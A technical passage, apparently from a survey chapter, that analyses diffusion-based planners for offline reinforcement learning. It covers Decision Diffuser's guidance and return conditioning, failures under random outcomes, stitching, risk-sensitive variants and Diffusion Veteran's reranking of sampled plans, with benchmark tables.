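Bradley and Nakkiran show that in the limit of many small steps, guidance with fresh noise amounts to alternating between denoising toward the ordinary conditional distribution and making a noisy correction toward a sharpened distribution at the current noise level. The sharpened distribution's exponent is $2\omega - 1$, which is larger than the guidance scale $\omega$ when $\omega > 1$. In that limit, a planner running at a scale of 1.8 corrects toward an exponent of 2.6.

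In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that the unconditional part of such a network is usually cruder than the conditional part. They instead model the unconditional part as a single broad Gaussian and the conditional part as several bumps at equal distances from its centre. For the sampler that adds no fresh noise, they derive the exact effect of guidance, which moves each bump to $\omega$ times its original distance from the centre and then favours samples close to the one that starts from zero noise. They found both effects in large image models.

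None of these papers tested plans, so the effect of strong guidance on planners is a conjecture. In images, strong guidance often reduces diversity and oversaturates colours, according to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026). In a plan, the equivalent might be a stride longer than any in the recordings, which the robot may be unable to perform.

Such distortions could be mild at the guidance scales Decision Diffuser uses. In experiments on a related kind of model for discrete data, *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found that samples departed from the sharpened distribution at every positive guidance strength, but at the weakest strength tested they stayed close to the ordinary conditional distribution. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) shows that guidance improves an average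 measure of how well samples fit the condition, while some individual samples get worse. This matters more for Decision Diffuser, which samples one plan and acts on it, than for someone who generates ten images and keeps one.

Some samplers are designed to target the sharpened distribution. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) describes one that first generates a sample with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adds some noise to it and denoises it with guidance. These extra rounds would require a lot of computation for a planner that replans at every step.

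### Less noise during denoising

Decision Diffuser also departs from the textbook sampler by multiplying the variance of the initial noise, and of the noise added at each step, by a factor $\alpha$. The rest of the step is unchanged. Ajay and colleagues call this low-temperature sampling and set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

In Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example, the process is linear, so halving the variance of all the noise halves the variance of the result. At a guidance scale of 1.8, the variance falls from 0.64 to 0.32, which is less than half that of the sharpened distribution. Low-temperature sampling is thus a second way to concentrate plans, and it would do so even at a scale of 1.

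Ajay and colleagues tested three values on Hopper medium-expert.

| Factor $\alpha$ on the noise variance | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 104.3 ± 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 111.8 ± 1.6 |
| 1 | 107.1 ± 3.5 |

With $\alpha = 0$, sampling is not random, so the same observed history always leads to the same plan. This setting scores only 7.5 points lower than $\alpha = 0.5$. If the spreads are standard errors over five training seeds, as in the paper's main results, that difference is about four times its own standard error and probably real. The 4.7-point difference between 0.5 and 1 is only 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The spread is widest at $\alpha = 1$, but five seeds per setting are too few to establish that it is really wider than at 0.5.

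The experiment covers one dataset, half of it expert behaviour, where all three settings score above 100. It suggests that removing the randomness altogether is a mistake on this task, but it can't show that 0.5 is the best value on other datasets or at other guidance scales.

### Scores, and where they come from

Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 on the nine locomotion datasets. In the same table, Diffuser averaged 75.3 and CQL, a value-based method, averaged 77.6.

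| Data | CQL | Diffuser | Decision Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 101.9 | 98.5 | 103.7 |
| Medium | 58.3 | 60.8 | 70.3 |
| Medium-replay | 72.6 | 66.7 | 71.4 |

Most of Decision Diffuser's advantage over Diffuser comes from the medium datasets, and much of that from Hopper medium, where the table lists 79.3 for Decision Diffuser and 58.5 for Diffuser. But Janner and colleagues report 74.3 for Diffuser on that dataset and an overall average of 77.5. Using their figures reduces the overall lead from 6.5 points to 4.3. On medium-replay data, the most varied recordings of the three, value learning did slightly better than Decision Diffuser.

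The Kitchen results favour Decision Diffuser more clearly. It scored 65 on the mixed data and 57 on the partial data, compared with 52.4 and 50.1 for CQL and 51.5 and 38 for plain imitation. The table has no Kitchen result for Diffuser. A score of 65 means the planner completed about 2.6 of the four subtasks on average, so it usually fell short of the full return it was conditioned on.

Unlike Diffuser, Decision Diffuser takes the return as an input and uses an inverse dynamics model. An ablation on Hopper separates the effects of these two changes by testing an intermediate design, CondDiffuser, which takes the return as an input but, like Diffuser, generates states and actions together.

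| Planner | Medium-expert | Medium | Medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 107.6 | 58.5 | 96.8 |
| CondDiffuser | 111.3 | 66.3 | 76.5 |
| Decision Diffuser | 111.8 | 79.3 | 100.0 |

CondDiffuser, which replaces Diffuser's return model with a return input, scored 3.7 and 7.8 points higher than Diffuser on two Hopper datasets but 20.3 points lower on the third, making it slightly worse on average. Using an inverse dynamics model to produce the actions then added 0.5, 13.0 and 23.5 points. The return input, the idea the paper is best known for, therefore accounts for none of the average gain on Hopper by itself.

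A block-pushing test supports the explanation that abruptly changing actions are hard to generate. With smooth position commands, CondDiffuser and Decision Diffuser succeeded about equally often (87.3% and 87.8% of attempts). With joint torques, Decision Diffuser succeeded in 84.7% of attempts and CondDiffuser in 71.8%.

Planning ahead also helped. A variant that generated only the next action from the state and the requested return scored lower than CondDiffuser on all three Hopper datasets. It scored 66.5 on medium-replay.

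### Constraints and skills as conditions

The input need not be a return. Ajay and colleagues also trained models on codes for constraints ("block 1 above block 2") and skills (a way of running). For several conditions at once, the sampler adds up their effects:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing, i) + \omega \sum_{j} \left[\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, y_j, i) - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing, i)\right].$$

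The derivation assumes that the conditions are independent once the trajectory is known. In a small test, each recorded path satisfied one of two conditions, either ending within a circle of radius 1 or ending outside a circle of radius 0.7. When given both conditions, the model produced paths that ended in the ring between the circles 91.3% of the time.

On the robot arm's block tasks, Decision Diffuser met single constraints in 58.0% of stacking attempts and 62.7% of rearranging attempts, compared with 45.6% and 58.9% for Diffuser. When given several constraints at once, in combinations that no demonstration had shown, it succeeded in 60.3% and 67.2% of attempts. A simulated four-legged robot that had learned bounding and pacing separately switched between the two gaits when asked for both, in a ratio of roughly 60 to 40.

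The results depended heavily on how the conditions were combined. When Ajay and colleagues summed the codes of two gaits into a single input, the robot produced no recognisable gait, because the network had never been trained on such an input. Requests for impossible combinations led to incoherent behaviour. Requesting a return that was never recorded from the current state can cause the same problem.

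### Does it stitch?

Ajay and colleagues also hypothesise that guidance with low-temperature sampling implicitly performs dynamic programming, joining pieces of poor trajectories into a good one.

Value learning does this explicitly. Suppose some trips run from A to a junction B in 25 steps and others from B to the goal in another 25, with a reward of 1 at the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$. The second set of trips gives B a value of about 0.78, and the update rule discounts this back to A, which gets a value of about 0.61. A return label counts only the rewards in its own recording, so the trips from A to B are labelled 0, and no recording that starts at A has the label 0.61.

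Decision Transformer, an earlier system, generates actions one at a time from a requested return. It may not reliably produce a desired combination if no recorded trajectory contains all of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as the system's central limitation.

Diffusion planners smooth trajectories locally, which Decision Transformer does not do. This smoothing let Diffuser join recorded trajectories where they crossed. But Decision Diffuser feeds the return into every block of the network. Because the return describes a whole trajectory, this may encourage the model to copy whole recorded trajectories, as *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* found when the inputs were the start and goal.

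The paper's demonstration uses a maze without inner walls. The data contain 500 trips from A to B and 500 from B to C, and the reward at each step is the negative distance to C. Starting from A, Decision Diffuser produced nearly straight paths that joined the two sets of trips. Ajay and colleagues show these paths in a figure and give no success rate. The test is also easy, because every recorded trip from A leads to B and the recorded trips from B lead to C. A planner that copied the data and replanned at B might reach C too. Adding a dead end that branches off at B would test whether conditioning on the return makes the planner choose the right continuation.

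Decision Diffuser has done badly on harder tests. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used mazes divided into regions. Each training trajectory stayed within one region, and neighbouring regions overlapped by a single block. Decision Diffuser reached the goal in 0%, 30% and 0% of attempts in the small, medium and large mazes. CompDiffuser, the paper's own planner, generates several short, overlapping plans that adjust to each other during denoising, and it succeeded every time. Another method, which used the same denoising network as CompDiffuser but averaged its predictions where the short plans overlap, reached 100%, 93% and 99%. All these planners received a goal and not a target return, so Decision Diffuser's failure is evidence against generating one long plan at once, but provides little evidence about the return input.

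In *Stitching Sub-Trajectories with Conditional Diffusion Model for Goal-Conditioned Offline RL*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) show Decision Diffuser plans that pass through walls in two D4RL mazes. They, too, conclude that Decision Diffuser cannot stitch well. Their pictures do not show how common such plans are, and in the same paper Decision Diffuser averages 121.5 on the three fixed-goal mazes, slightly more than Diffuser.

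Their planner, SSD, generates short pieces of a trajectory. Its diffusion model is conditioned on a goal and a learned action value, whereas Decision Diffuser is conditioned on a recorded return. The value is learned through dynamic programming, so a step from A toward B gets credit for what can follow. SSD averaged 154.2 on the same mazes. In this case, better stitching came from bringing back the value learning that Decision Diffuser was designed to avoid.

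### A fixed target goes out of date

Decision Diffuser requests a return of 1 at the start of an episode and again at every replanning. Killingberg and Langseth (2026), in *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning*, describe its input as the return-to-go, the reward still to come from the plan's first state. That quantity changes as the episode proceeds. A consistent target would change with it:

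$$y_{t+1} = \frac{y_t - r_t}{\gamma}.$$

In the maze, taking the corridor from the start gives a return of 0.61. Halfway along it, the return still to come is 0.78, because the goal is closer and the reward is discounted less. If the planner's target stayed at 0.61 there, it would correspond to a trip with another 50 steps to go instead of 25. No recorded trip from A achieved a return of 1, so a target fixed at 1 from the beginning is unrealistic until the planner is next to the goal.

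When rewards arrive steadily, the fixed target is instead too high late in the episode. If an agent can earn at most 1 per step for 1,000 steps, without discounting, it can earn at most 100 in the last 100 steps, a tenth of the fixed target. Discounting narrows this gap considerably. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximum return is about 100 at the start and 63 with 100 steps left, which may be why the fixed target doesn't obviously hurt the locomotion scores.

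Updating the target cannot correct a bad starting value. A target of 1 at the corridor entrance would grow to 1.29 by the halfway point, which is more than any trajectory can earn. Ajay and colleagues don't report a comparison between fixed and updated targets, so the size of the effect of updating in Decision Diffuser is unknown.

Kim and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the requested value should suit the task rather than always be the maximum. SSD did best with a target of 0.2 in the smallest maze, 0.05 in the medium one and 0.0125 in the largest. Longer routes have lower discounted values, so the best target fell as the mazes grew.

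### Return conditioning in 2026

Researchers continue to build on this approach. *Muninn* (2026), a method for speeding up trajectory diffusion models, uses a retrained Decision Diffuser as one of its test systems, again conditioned on a return-to-go that is sometimes dropped during training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a diffusion model that uses classifier-free guidance to predict future states and rewards from the current state, the current action and a target return-to-go. These predictions help estimate values for training a separate policy.

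Killingberg and Langseth kept the return input and the inverse dynamics model but replaced the diffusion model with a Bayesian flow network. This network refines the parameters of a probability distribution step by step, rather than a noisy sample, so it can handle discrete states directly. On the nine locomotion datasets, their planner averaged 77.0 over three seeds. It beat Decision Diffuser's published scores on two HalfCheetah datasets and scored lower on the other seven. It also used 20-step plans and only 10 sampling steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the network type.

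The grid-world experiments are a better-controlled comparison, because the flow network and a discrete diffusion planner shared the same data, architecture and conditioning. In three of these tasks the planners received a return. Both nearly always succeeded at walking to a goal and at fetching a key to open a door. In the third task, the agent had to move an obstacle before picking up a box. The flow network succeeded in 32.7% of episodes and the diffusion model in 37.0%, with large differences between training seeds. All 3,000 training trajectories for that task ended in success, so a shortage of successful examples doesn't explain the failures.

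## Block pushing with random disturbances: when a high return was luck

D4RL's locomotion and maze tasks are almost deterministic, so they are a poor test of how luck affects a planner. Ajay and colleagues therefore added randomness to the torque-controlled version of their block-pushing task.

### The experiment

A simulated arm has 60 time steps to push a red cube onto a green circle and earns a reward of 1 when the cube gets there. The circle stays in place, while the cube starts near the gripper at a random angle. At every step, with probability $p$, the simulator replaces the planner's action with a random one.

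Ajay and colleagues built a separate dataset of a million transitions for each value of $p$. They trained a soft actor-critic agent on the task and combined random behaviour from the start of its training with expert behaviour from the end. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| $p$ | Random actions per 60 steps | Plain imitation | Diffuser | CQL | Decision Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
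| 0 | 0 | 55.2 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 84.7 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 49.3 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 25.8 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| 0.15 | 9 | 15.1 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 41.3 |

Decision Diffuser lost about half of its success rate. As the noise increased, its lead over CQL, the value-based method, grew from 11.5 points to 15.5, then shrank to 2.0, and at the highest noise level CQL was 0.9 points ahead. Ajay and colleagues attribute the decline to luck in the recorded returns, because a planner that conditions on return can't separate the effects of good actions from those of chance, and so may copy poor actions that happened to produce a high return.

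The experiment supports this explanation only weakly. Plain imitation ignores returns, yet it lost 40 points, nearly as many as Decision Diffuser. Decision Diffuser's lead over imitation fell only slightly, from 29.5 points without noise to 26.2 at the highest noise level. Its lead over CQL shrank by 12.4 points over the same range, but that decrease is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

The task also lacks an obvious gamble. The simulator is equally likely to interfere whatever the arm does, so no action's success depends much more on luck than another's. Noise could have hurt the planner in other ways, such as by making it harder to learn which action leads from one state to the next. A clearer test would offer a choice between a risky action and a safe one.

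### A gamble and a safe action

Suppose a gamble returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always returns 6. Half of the recordings contain the gamble and half the safe action. The gamble returns 1 on average, so the agent should always choose the safe action.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the formula for a policy that conditions on a return $g$. With unlimited data, it chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

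$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy. Only the gamble ever paid 10, so a request for 10 gives

$$\pi(\text{gamble} \mid 10) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1.$$

The agent always gambles and earns 1 on average, less than the 3.5 it would earn by copying the data. The formula describes policies that generate one action at a time, but it also applies to Decision Diffuser. With exact models and a guidance scale of 1, the planned next state follows the same distribution as the next state in recordings with the requested return. If the action can be determined from that state, the planner chooses each action as often as it appears in those recordings.

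Reranking can repeat the error. A diffusion model that has learned the data perfectly generates the safe plan 50% of the time, a losing gamble 45% of the time and a winning gamble 5% of the time. An accurate return model scores these plans 6, 0 and 10. With five samples, the planner usually picks the safe plan because none of the samples is a winning gamble. With 50 samples, at least one is a winning gamble 92% of the time, and the planner executes it.

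| Method | Chance of gambling | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the data | 50% | 3.5 |
| Request a return of 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Request a return of 6 | 0% | 6.0 |
| Diffuser's exponential weighting, $\beta = 1$ | 85% | 1.8 |
| Best of 5 plans | 24% | 4.8 |
| Best of 50 plans | 92% | 1.4 |

A more accurate return model would not help, because a trajectory that contains the winning state does earn 10. But the agent can choose only whether to gamble, not whether it wins. To rank the options correctly, the return model would have to score each action by its expected return over the possible outcomes, which is 1 for the gamble and 6 for the safe action. Replanning doesn't help either, because the agent observes the outcome only after it has gambled.

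### When conditioning on a return works

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves exactly which targets a return-conditioned policy can achieve every time, assuming unlimited data and a perfect model. The policy can reliably hit a target if, in the recordings that reached it, the environment responded to each action with the same probabilities as in the recordings overall. If the responses were more favourable in the recordings that reached the target, it can't. The gamble won in every recording that earned 10, but it doesn't always win, so no policy can earn 10 every time.

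More data would not correct this. Paster and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on between 5% and 100% of five million recorded steps from a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, and its performance did not improve as the amount of data increased.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a number on the possible shortfall. For episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, they assume three conditions:

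- Coverage: from every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recordings earned the target return.
- Near-determinism: each action leads to its usual reward and next state, except with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- Consistency: the target falls by the amount of each reward received. Decision Diffuser's fixed target breaks this condition.

The average return then falls short of the target by at most

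$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

If nothing after the starting state is random, $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy earns exactly the return the user requests. If that is also the best achievable return, the policy is optimal.

A little randomness can undo this when the target return is rare. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, a safe action pays $1-\epsilon$ and a gamble pays 1 with probability $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the environment behaves as usual at least 99% of the time. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 nevertheless gambles every time and earns 0.01 on average instead of 0.99. High targets select the recordings in which something unusual happened, so randomness does the most damage when few recordings reached the target. The bound reflects this by dividing $\epsilon$ by $\alpha$.

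*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl and Szehr, 2025) likewise proved that related methods behave near-optimally when the environment is sufficiently close to deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound is far too loose to be useful for block pushing with 5% random actions. Over 60 steps, it exceeds 500 even with perfect coverage, although rewards of at most 1 per step can total at most 60. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the planner will do well, though its success rate was 77.3%.

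Data can also fail to cover high returns when the environment has no randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded a point moving at random on a plane with a rewarding goal region at the centre and a ring of penalties around it. Recorded paths that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so few or none had a positive return, and methods that condition on return never learned to achieve one.

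### Success conditioning as cautious improvement

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defends the approach by comparing it with the recorded behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour. Suppose each recording either succeeded or failed, and a policy copies the actions in the successful ones. Russo proved that the exact version of this policy succeeds at least as often as the behaviour policy that produced the recordings, even in a random environment.

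Another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues fits both accounts. A good action succeeds 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of the recordings. The other recordings contain an action that succeeds 10% of the time. Overall, 18% of the recordings succeed, and each action accounts for half of those successes. Conditioning on success therefore gives a policy that chooses each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. This is far above the data's 18% but far below the 90% that always choosing the good action would achieve.

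Russo also proved that conditioning on success solves an optimisation problem. Among policies that stay within a certain distance of the recorded behaviour, it finds the one with the largest improvement, as estimated at the states the behaviour policy visits. The distance measure, $\chi^2$ divergence, heavily penalises actions that were rare in the data. The data also determine how far the policy may move. At each state, the relative gain from switching to the new policy's action choice equals

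$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2,$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the success rate after action $a$, and $a$ varies as it does in the recordings. Russo calls $\mathcal{I}$ the action-influence. When actions hardly differ in their success rates, the policy hardly changes. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning on success raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes only 1% of the gap to the better action.

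This seems to conflict with the gamble, where conditioning on 10 made the agent worse than the data. Russo attributes such failures to a mismatch between the success criterion and the evaluation objective. "The return was 10" is a poor stand-in for "the return was high on average". A faithful criterion scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each recording a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. The safe action then succeeds 60% of the time and the gamble 10% of the time. Conditioning on success gives

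$$\pi(\text{gamble} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = \frac{1}{7},$$

and the average return rises from 3.5 to about 5.3. The increase of 51% matches the formula, since the two success rates have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

Russo compares any other criterion with the faithful one through

$$\frac{\text{gain with the other criterion}}{\text{gain with the faithful criterion}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}}{\mathcal{I}}} \times \text{correlation},$$

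where $\tilde{\mathcal{I}}$ is the action-influence under the other criterion. The correlation measures whether the two criteria favour the same actions. For a request of 10 it is −1, because that criterion favours the gamble. The action-influence is also higher, at 1 instead of 0.51, so the ratio is −1.4. The agent loses 2.5 where the faithful criterion would have gained about 1.8.

A strict criterion for success can also help. Russo simulated a choice among 100 actions, one of which reliably returned about 0.9, while the others averaged 0.5 but varied widely. Counting only fairly high returns as successes improved the policy much more than the faithful criterion did. At still higher thresholds, the other actions exceeded the threshold more often than the reliable one, and the policy became worse than the data.

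The block-pushing results are at least consistent with Russo's theorem. The task rewards only success and the evaluation counts only successes, so requesting a high return is close to a faithful criterion, and Decision Diffuser stayed well above imitation at every noise level. But the theorem applies only to exact conditioning, not to a guidance scale above 1 or a trained network with errors. The improvement over imitation also doesn't make the plans realistic. The planner still samples from successful trajectories, including their lucky events, which the agent can't reproduce by copying the actions.

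### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

Ajay and colleagues suggest conditioning Decision Diffuser on information about future states instead of returns. This would not be enough for the gamble, because the winning state is also a future state. The condition has to exclude any information about random outcomes in the environment.

In Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, one network sorts recordings into clusters, and a second predicts the environment's next state with the help of the cluster label. Training penalises the first network whenever its label makes that prediction easier, so the label should carry information about the agent's behaviour but not about luck. ESPER then replaces each recording's return with the average for its cluster. In the gamble, both winning and losing bets would be assigned a return of 1, and a request for 6 would select the safe action.

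Paster and colleagues tested this with Decision Transformer's architecture. In a small gambling task where the best action always gives a reward of 1, ESPER averaged 1.0, while ordinary return conditioning averaged −0.02. In 2048, ESPER reached the winning tile in 81% of games, versus 57% for return conditioning and 70% for CQL.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, criticise ESPER for ignoring randomness in the rewards. Conditioning on a cluster's average return can also blend two different behaviours that happen to earn the same average. Their own method replaces the return with a learned code $z$ that summarises the future of a trajectory. The code must satisfy

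$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to and including state $s_t$, and $\mathrm{MI}$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For an agent that already knows the history and its own action, the code must reveal nothing more about the next reward or state. It can encode the decision to gamble but not the win.

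To act, the agent samples many codes, estimates the average return for each and follows the policy for the code with the highest estimate. This is reranking restricted to what the agent controls. Yang and colleagues proved that the estimated return equals the average return the agent earns, provided the constraints hold exactly, the data reflect the real environment and the networks make no errors.

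In experiments, the constraints hold only approximately. Yang and colleagues first tested their method on a choice between two actions, where the better action was rare in the data. Return conditioning did not favour either action, while their method came close to the best achievable reward. They then tested it on FrozenLake, a grid world in which the agent can slip sideways, and mixed random actions into the recordings. With 30% random actions, their method and Decision Transformer performed similarly. With 70%, Decision Transformer was little better than imitation, while their method still learned reasonable behaviour. Evidently, data quality mattered as well as randomness in the environment.

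Yang and colleagues built the method on Decision Transformer and acknowledge that it does not solve stitching. The method would need adapting for a diffusion planner, because the planner's plans contain future states and therefore chance outcomes, even if the condition does not.

A more modest fix keeps the return as an input. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) describes a version of Decision Transformer that also learns to predict each action's expected return. Training then favours actions whose predicted returns are higher than those in the data.

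### Predicting a distribution of returns

*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) adds a return model to a diffusion planner that, like Decision Diffuser, plans only states. The return model predicts a set of quantiles, the values below which given fractions of returns fall, instead of a single number. Gong trains it on the returns observed in the recordings, using noisy versions of the planned states.

The user can choose how much risk to accept at planning time, without retraining the model. For a cautious planner, gradient guidance raises the average of the lowest quantiles, which estimates the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Guidance by the highest quantiles instead makes the planner seek risk.

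If the planned states do not show whether the gamble succeeded, the worst tenth of its outcomes averages 0, so the planner chooses the safe 6 under the cautious setting. Under the risk-seeking setting, it scores the gamble at 10 and chooses that instead. But if the plan already contains the winning state, every quantile is 10, and the planner chooses the gamble even under the cautious setting. Predicting a distribution therefore helps only with chance events whose outcomes the plan does not show, such as a random penalty or events after its last step.

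Gong's main benchmark adds this kind of luck to the locomotion tasks through random penalties when a robot moves too fast or loses its posture. Gong compared methods on nine datasets by their mean return and by the average of their worst tenth of episodes, and RS-Diffuser had the best result in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Many of the leads were small. On the expert Walker2d data, RS-Diffuser's mean of 2,204 was only 6 points above that of UDAC, a risk-sensitive method with a diffusion policy, and the spread between seeds was about 100. For two datasets, the reported average of RS-Diffuser's worst episodes is higher than its overall mean, which is impossible, so Gong may have swapped those columns.

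In a navigation task, a four-legged robot could take a short route through a hazardous region or a longer, safer one. With RS-Diffuser, the robot averaged 269 time steps per episode in the hazard, compared with 292 with UDAC and 1,902 with Diffusion-QL, a diffusion policy that does not account for risk.

As expected, a more cautious risk setting lowered the mean return but improved the worst episodes. On the medium HalfCheetah data, guidance by the worst 5% of outcomes gave a mean return of 408 and an average of 305 in the worst tenth of episodes. Guidance by the worst 20% gave 452 and 271. Gong did not test the same planner with guidance by the mean return, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the planner's advantage comes from predicting a distribution.

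## Diffusion Veteran: sampling many plans and keeping the best

Diffuser and Decision Diffuser both alter the denoising process to get higher returns, and most planners before Diffusion Veteran used one of their two kinds of guidance. Diffusion Veteran uses reranking, which chooses among finished plans without changing the denoising process. It was the best design Lu and colleagues found after training and evaluating more than 6,000 diffusion models.

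### The algorithm

Training produces three networks from the same recordings:

- The planner, a diffusion model, learns to generate $H$ states, starting with the current one. Successive states lie $M$ time steps apart, and $M$ is called the stride.
- The inverse dynamics model learns to name the action taken in state $s_t$, given $s_t$ and the state $M$ steps later.
- The return model learns to predict the discounted sum of rewards from time $t$ to the end of the recording, given the $H$ recorded states.

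To choose an action, Diffusion Veteran then does the following:

1. Observe the current state $s$ and fix it as the first state of $N$ plans.
2. Denoise each plan from its own random noise in 20 steps, without guidance.
3. Score the finished plans with the return model $V$ and keep the best, $\tau^* = \arg\max_k V(\tau_k)$.
4. Give $s$ and the second state of $\tau^*$ to the inverse dynamics model, execute the action it names, and start again.

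Lu and colleagues set $N$ to 50. The stride depends on the task. A plan of 32 states covers 31 time steps at a stride of 1 and 775 at a stride of 25. With the longer stride, the inverse dynamics model must predict the first of 25 actions leading to a fairly distant state, so it works more like a small policy for reaching nearby goals.

In the mazes, Lu and colleagues trained on a reward of −1 per time step, so shorter routes score higher. In the locomotion tasks, they gave more weight to recorded behaviour that did better than expected. This biases the planner towards better behaviour even before reranking, so the locomotion scores reflect both the weighting and the reranking.

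### Why score finished plans

Diffuser's return model scores plans that are still noisy, so its gradient only approximates the correct one. Reranking avoids this problem by scoring plans only after the noise has been removed. Its return model can therefore train on clean recordings alone, which took 200,000 training steps, compared with the million that Lu and colleagues used for a version trained on noisy recordings.

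Reranking also requires less of the return model because it uses only the order of the predicted returns. Gradient guidance relies on the slope of the predictions, which can be misleading even where the predictions are accurate. Dividing all rewards by ten would weaken gradient guidance but would not change which of 50 plans scores highest. Reranking has no guidance scale to tune.

The candidates all come from the unguided planner, so the return model can't push a plan away from the data the way a gradient can. But it can still pick a bad candidate. It was trained only on recordings of feasible behavior, so nothing in its training taught it to give a low score to a plan that goes through a wall. *Shortcut Trajectory Planning for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that infeasible plans may therefore get high scores. Later planners address this by reranking for feasibility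 as well as return. Scoring clean plans doesn't correct for luck either, because a plan in which a gamble succeeds still gets the high score that goes with success.

### How many samples are enough

Reranking can only find a good plan if the planner generates one. If a fraction $p$ of its plans are good, the chance that $N$ independent samples include at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

| Share of good plans | 20 samples | 50 samples |
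|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% |

In the maze where one trip in ten takes the corridor, 50 samples are almost certain to include a corridor plan. If only one trip in a thousand took it, the planner would need about 2,560 samples for a 92% chance of including one. Because the planner samples afresh at every step, these odds depend on the share of good plans from the current state.

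The same formula applies to bad plans that the return model overrates. Suppose the planner generates a plan through a wall once in 10,000 samples, and the return model scores it above every feasible plan. With 50 samples, the chance of picking such a plan is 0.5% per decision. With 5,000 samples, it is 39%. Increasing $N$ makes both rare successes and rare errors more likely to appear, and the return model's scores don't distinguish between them.

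In *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025) show this happening in the large ball maze. A single sample often misses the good routes, while selecting from 500 or 5,000 candidates tends to favour plans that are unlike the data and have inflated scores. They also compared scores for different numbers of candidates on four families of D4RL tasks and found the same trade-off between finding good plans and avoiding ones unlike the data.

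In *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) varied the number of candidates, $N$, from 1 to 100 in a different system. They trained a small, fast policy to reproduce the choices of a slow diffusion model. The policy proposes $N$ single actions, and a learned value function picks one.

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
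|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 65.4 | 76.1 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 79.1 | 76.3 | 72.9 |
| Maze2D | 161.3 | 164.7 | 164.5 | 163.4 | 161.7 | 160.4 | 158.4 |
| Kitchen | 80.4 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.6 |

Most of the benefit came from the first five candidates. The AntMaze average combines scores that changed in opposite directions. On one large-maze dataset, the score rose from 3.8 with one candidate to 72.9 with 20, while on one medium-maze dataset it fell from 92.1 with one to 64.7 with 100. These results may not carry over to whole plans. For Diffusion Veteran itself, Lu and colleagues list only 1, 20 and 50 as the numbers of candidates they tried.

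Extra samples also help less when they are similar. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) makes this point about single actions, where the best candidate becomes hardly better than a typical one as the policy concentrates on a few actions.

### Comparing the three methods

Lu and colleagues compared reranking with gradient guidance, classifier-free guidance and no guidance, using the same planner design. They tried several strides for each method on the D4RL tasks and one stride on Adroit, a set of eight tasks with a simulated hand. The table shows each method's best average.

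| Method | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D | Adroit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 64.5 | 68.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Gradient guidance | 62.3 | 71.3 | 127.3 | 62.0 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 88.6 | 57.1 | 93.5 | 67.7 |
| Reranking | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 | 69.5 |

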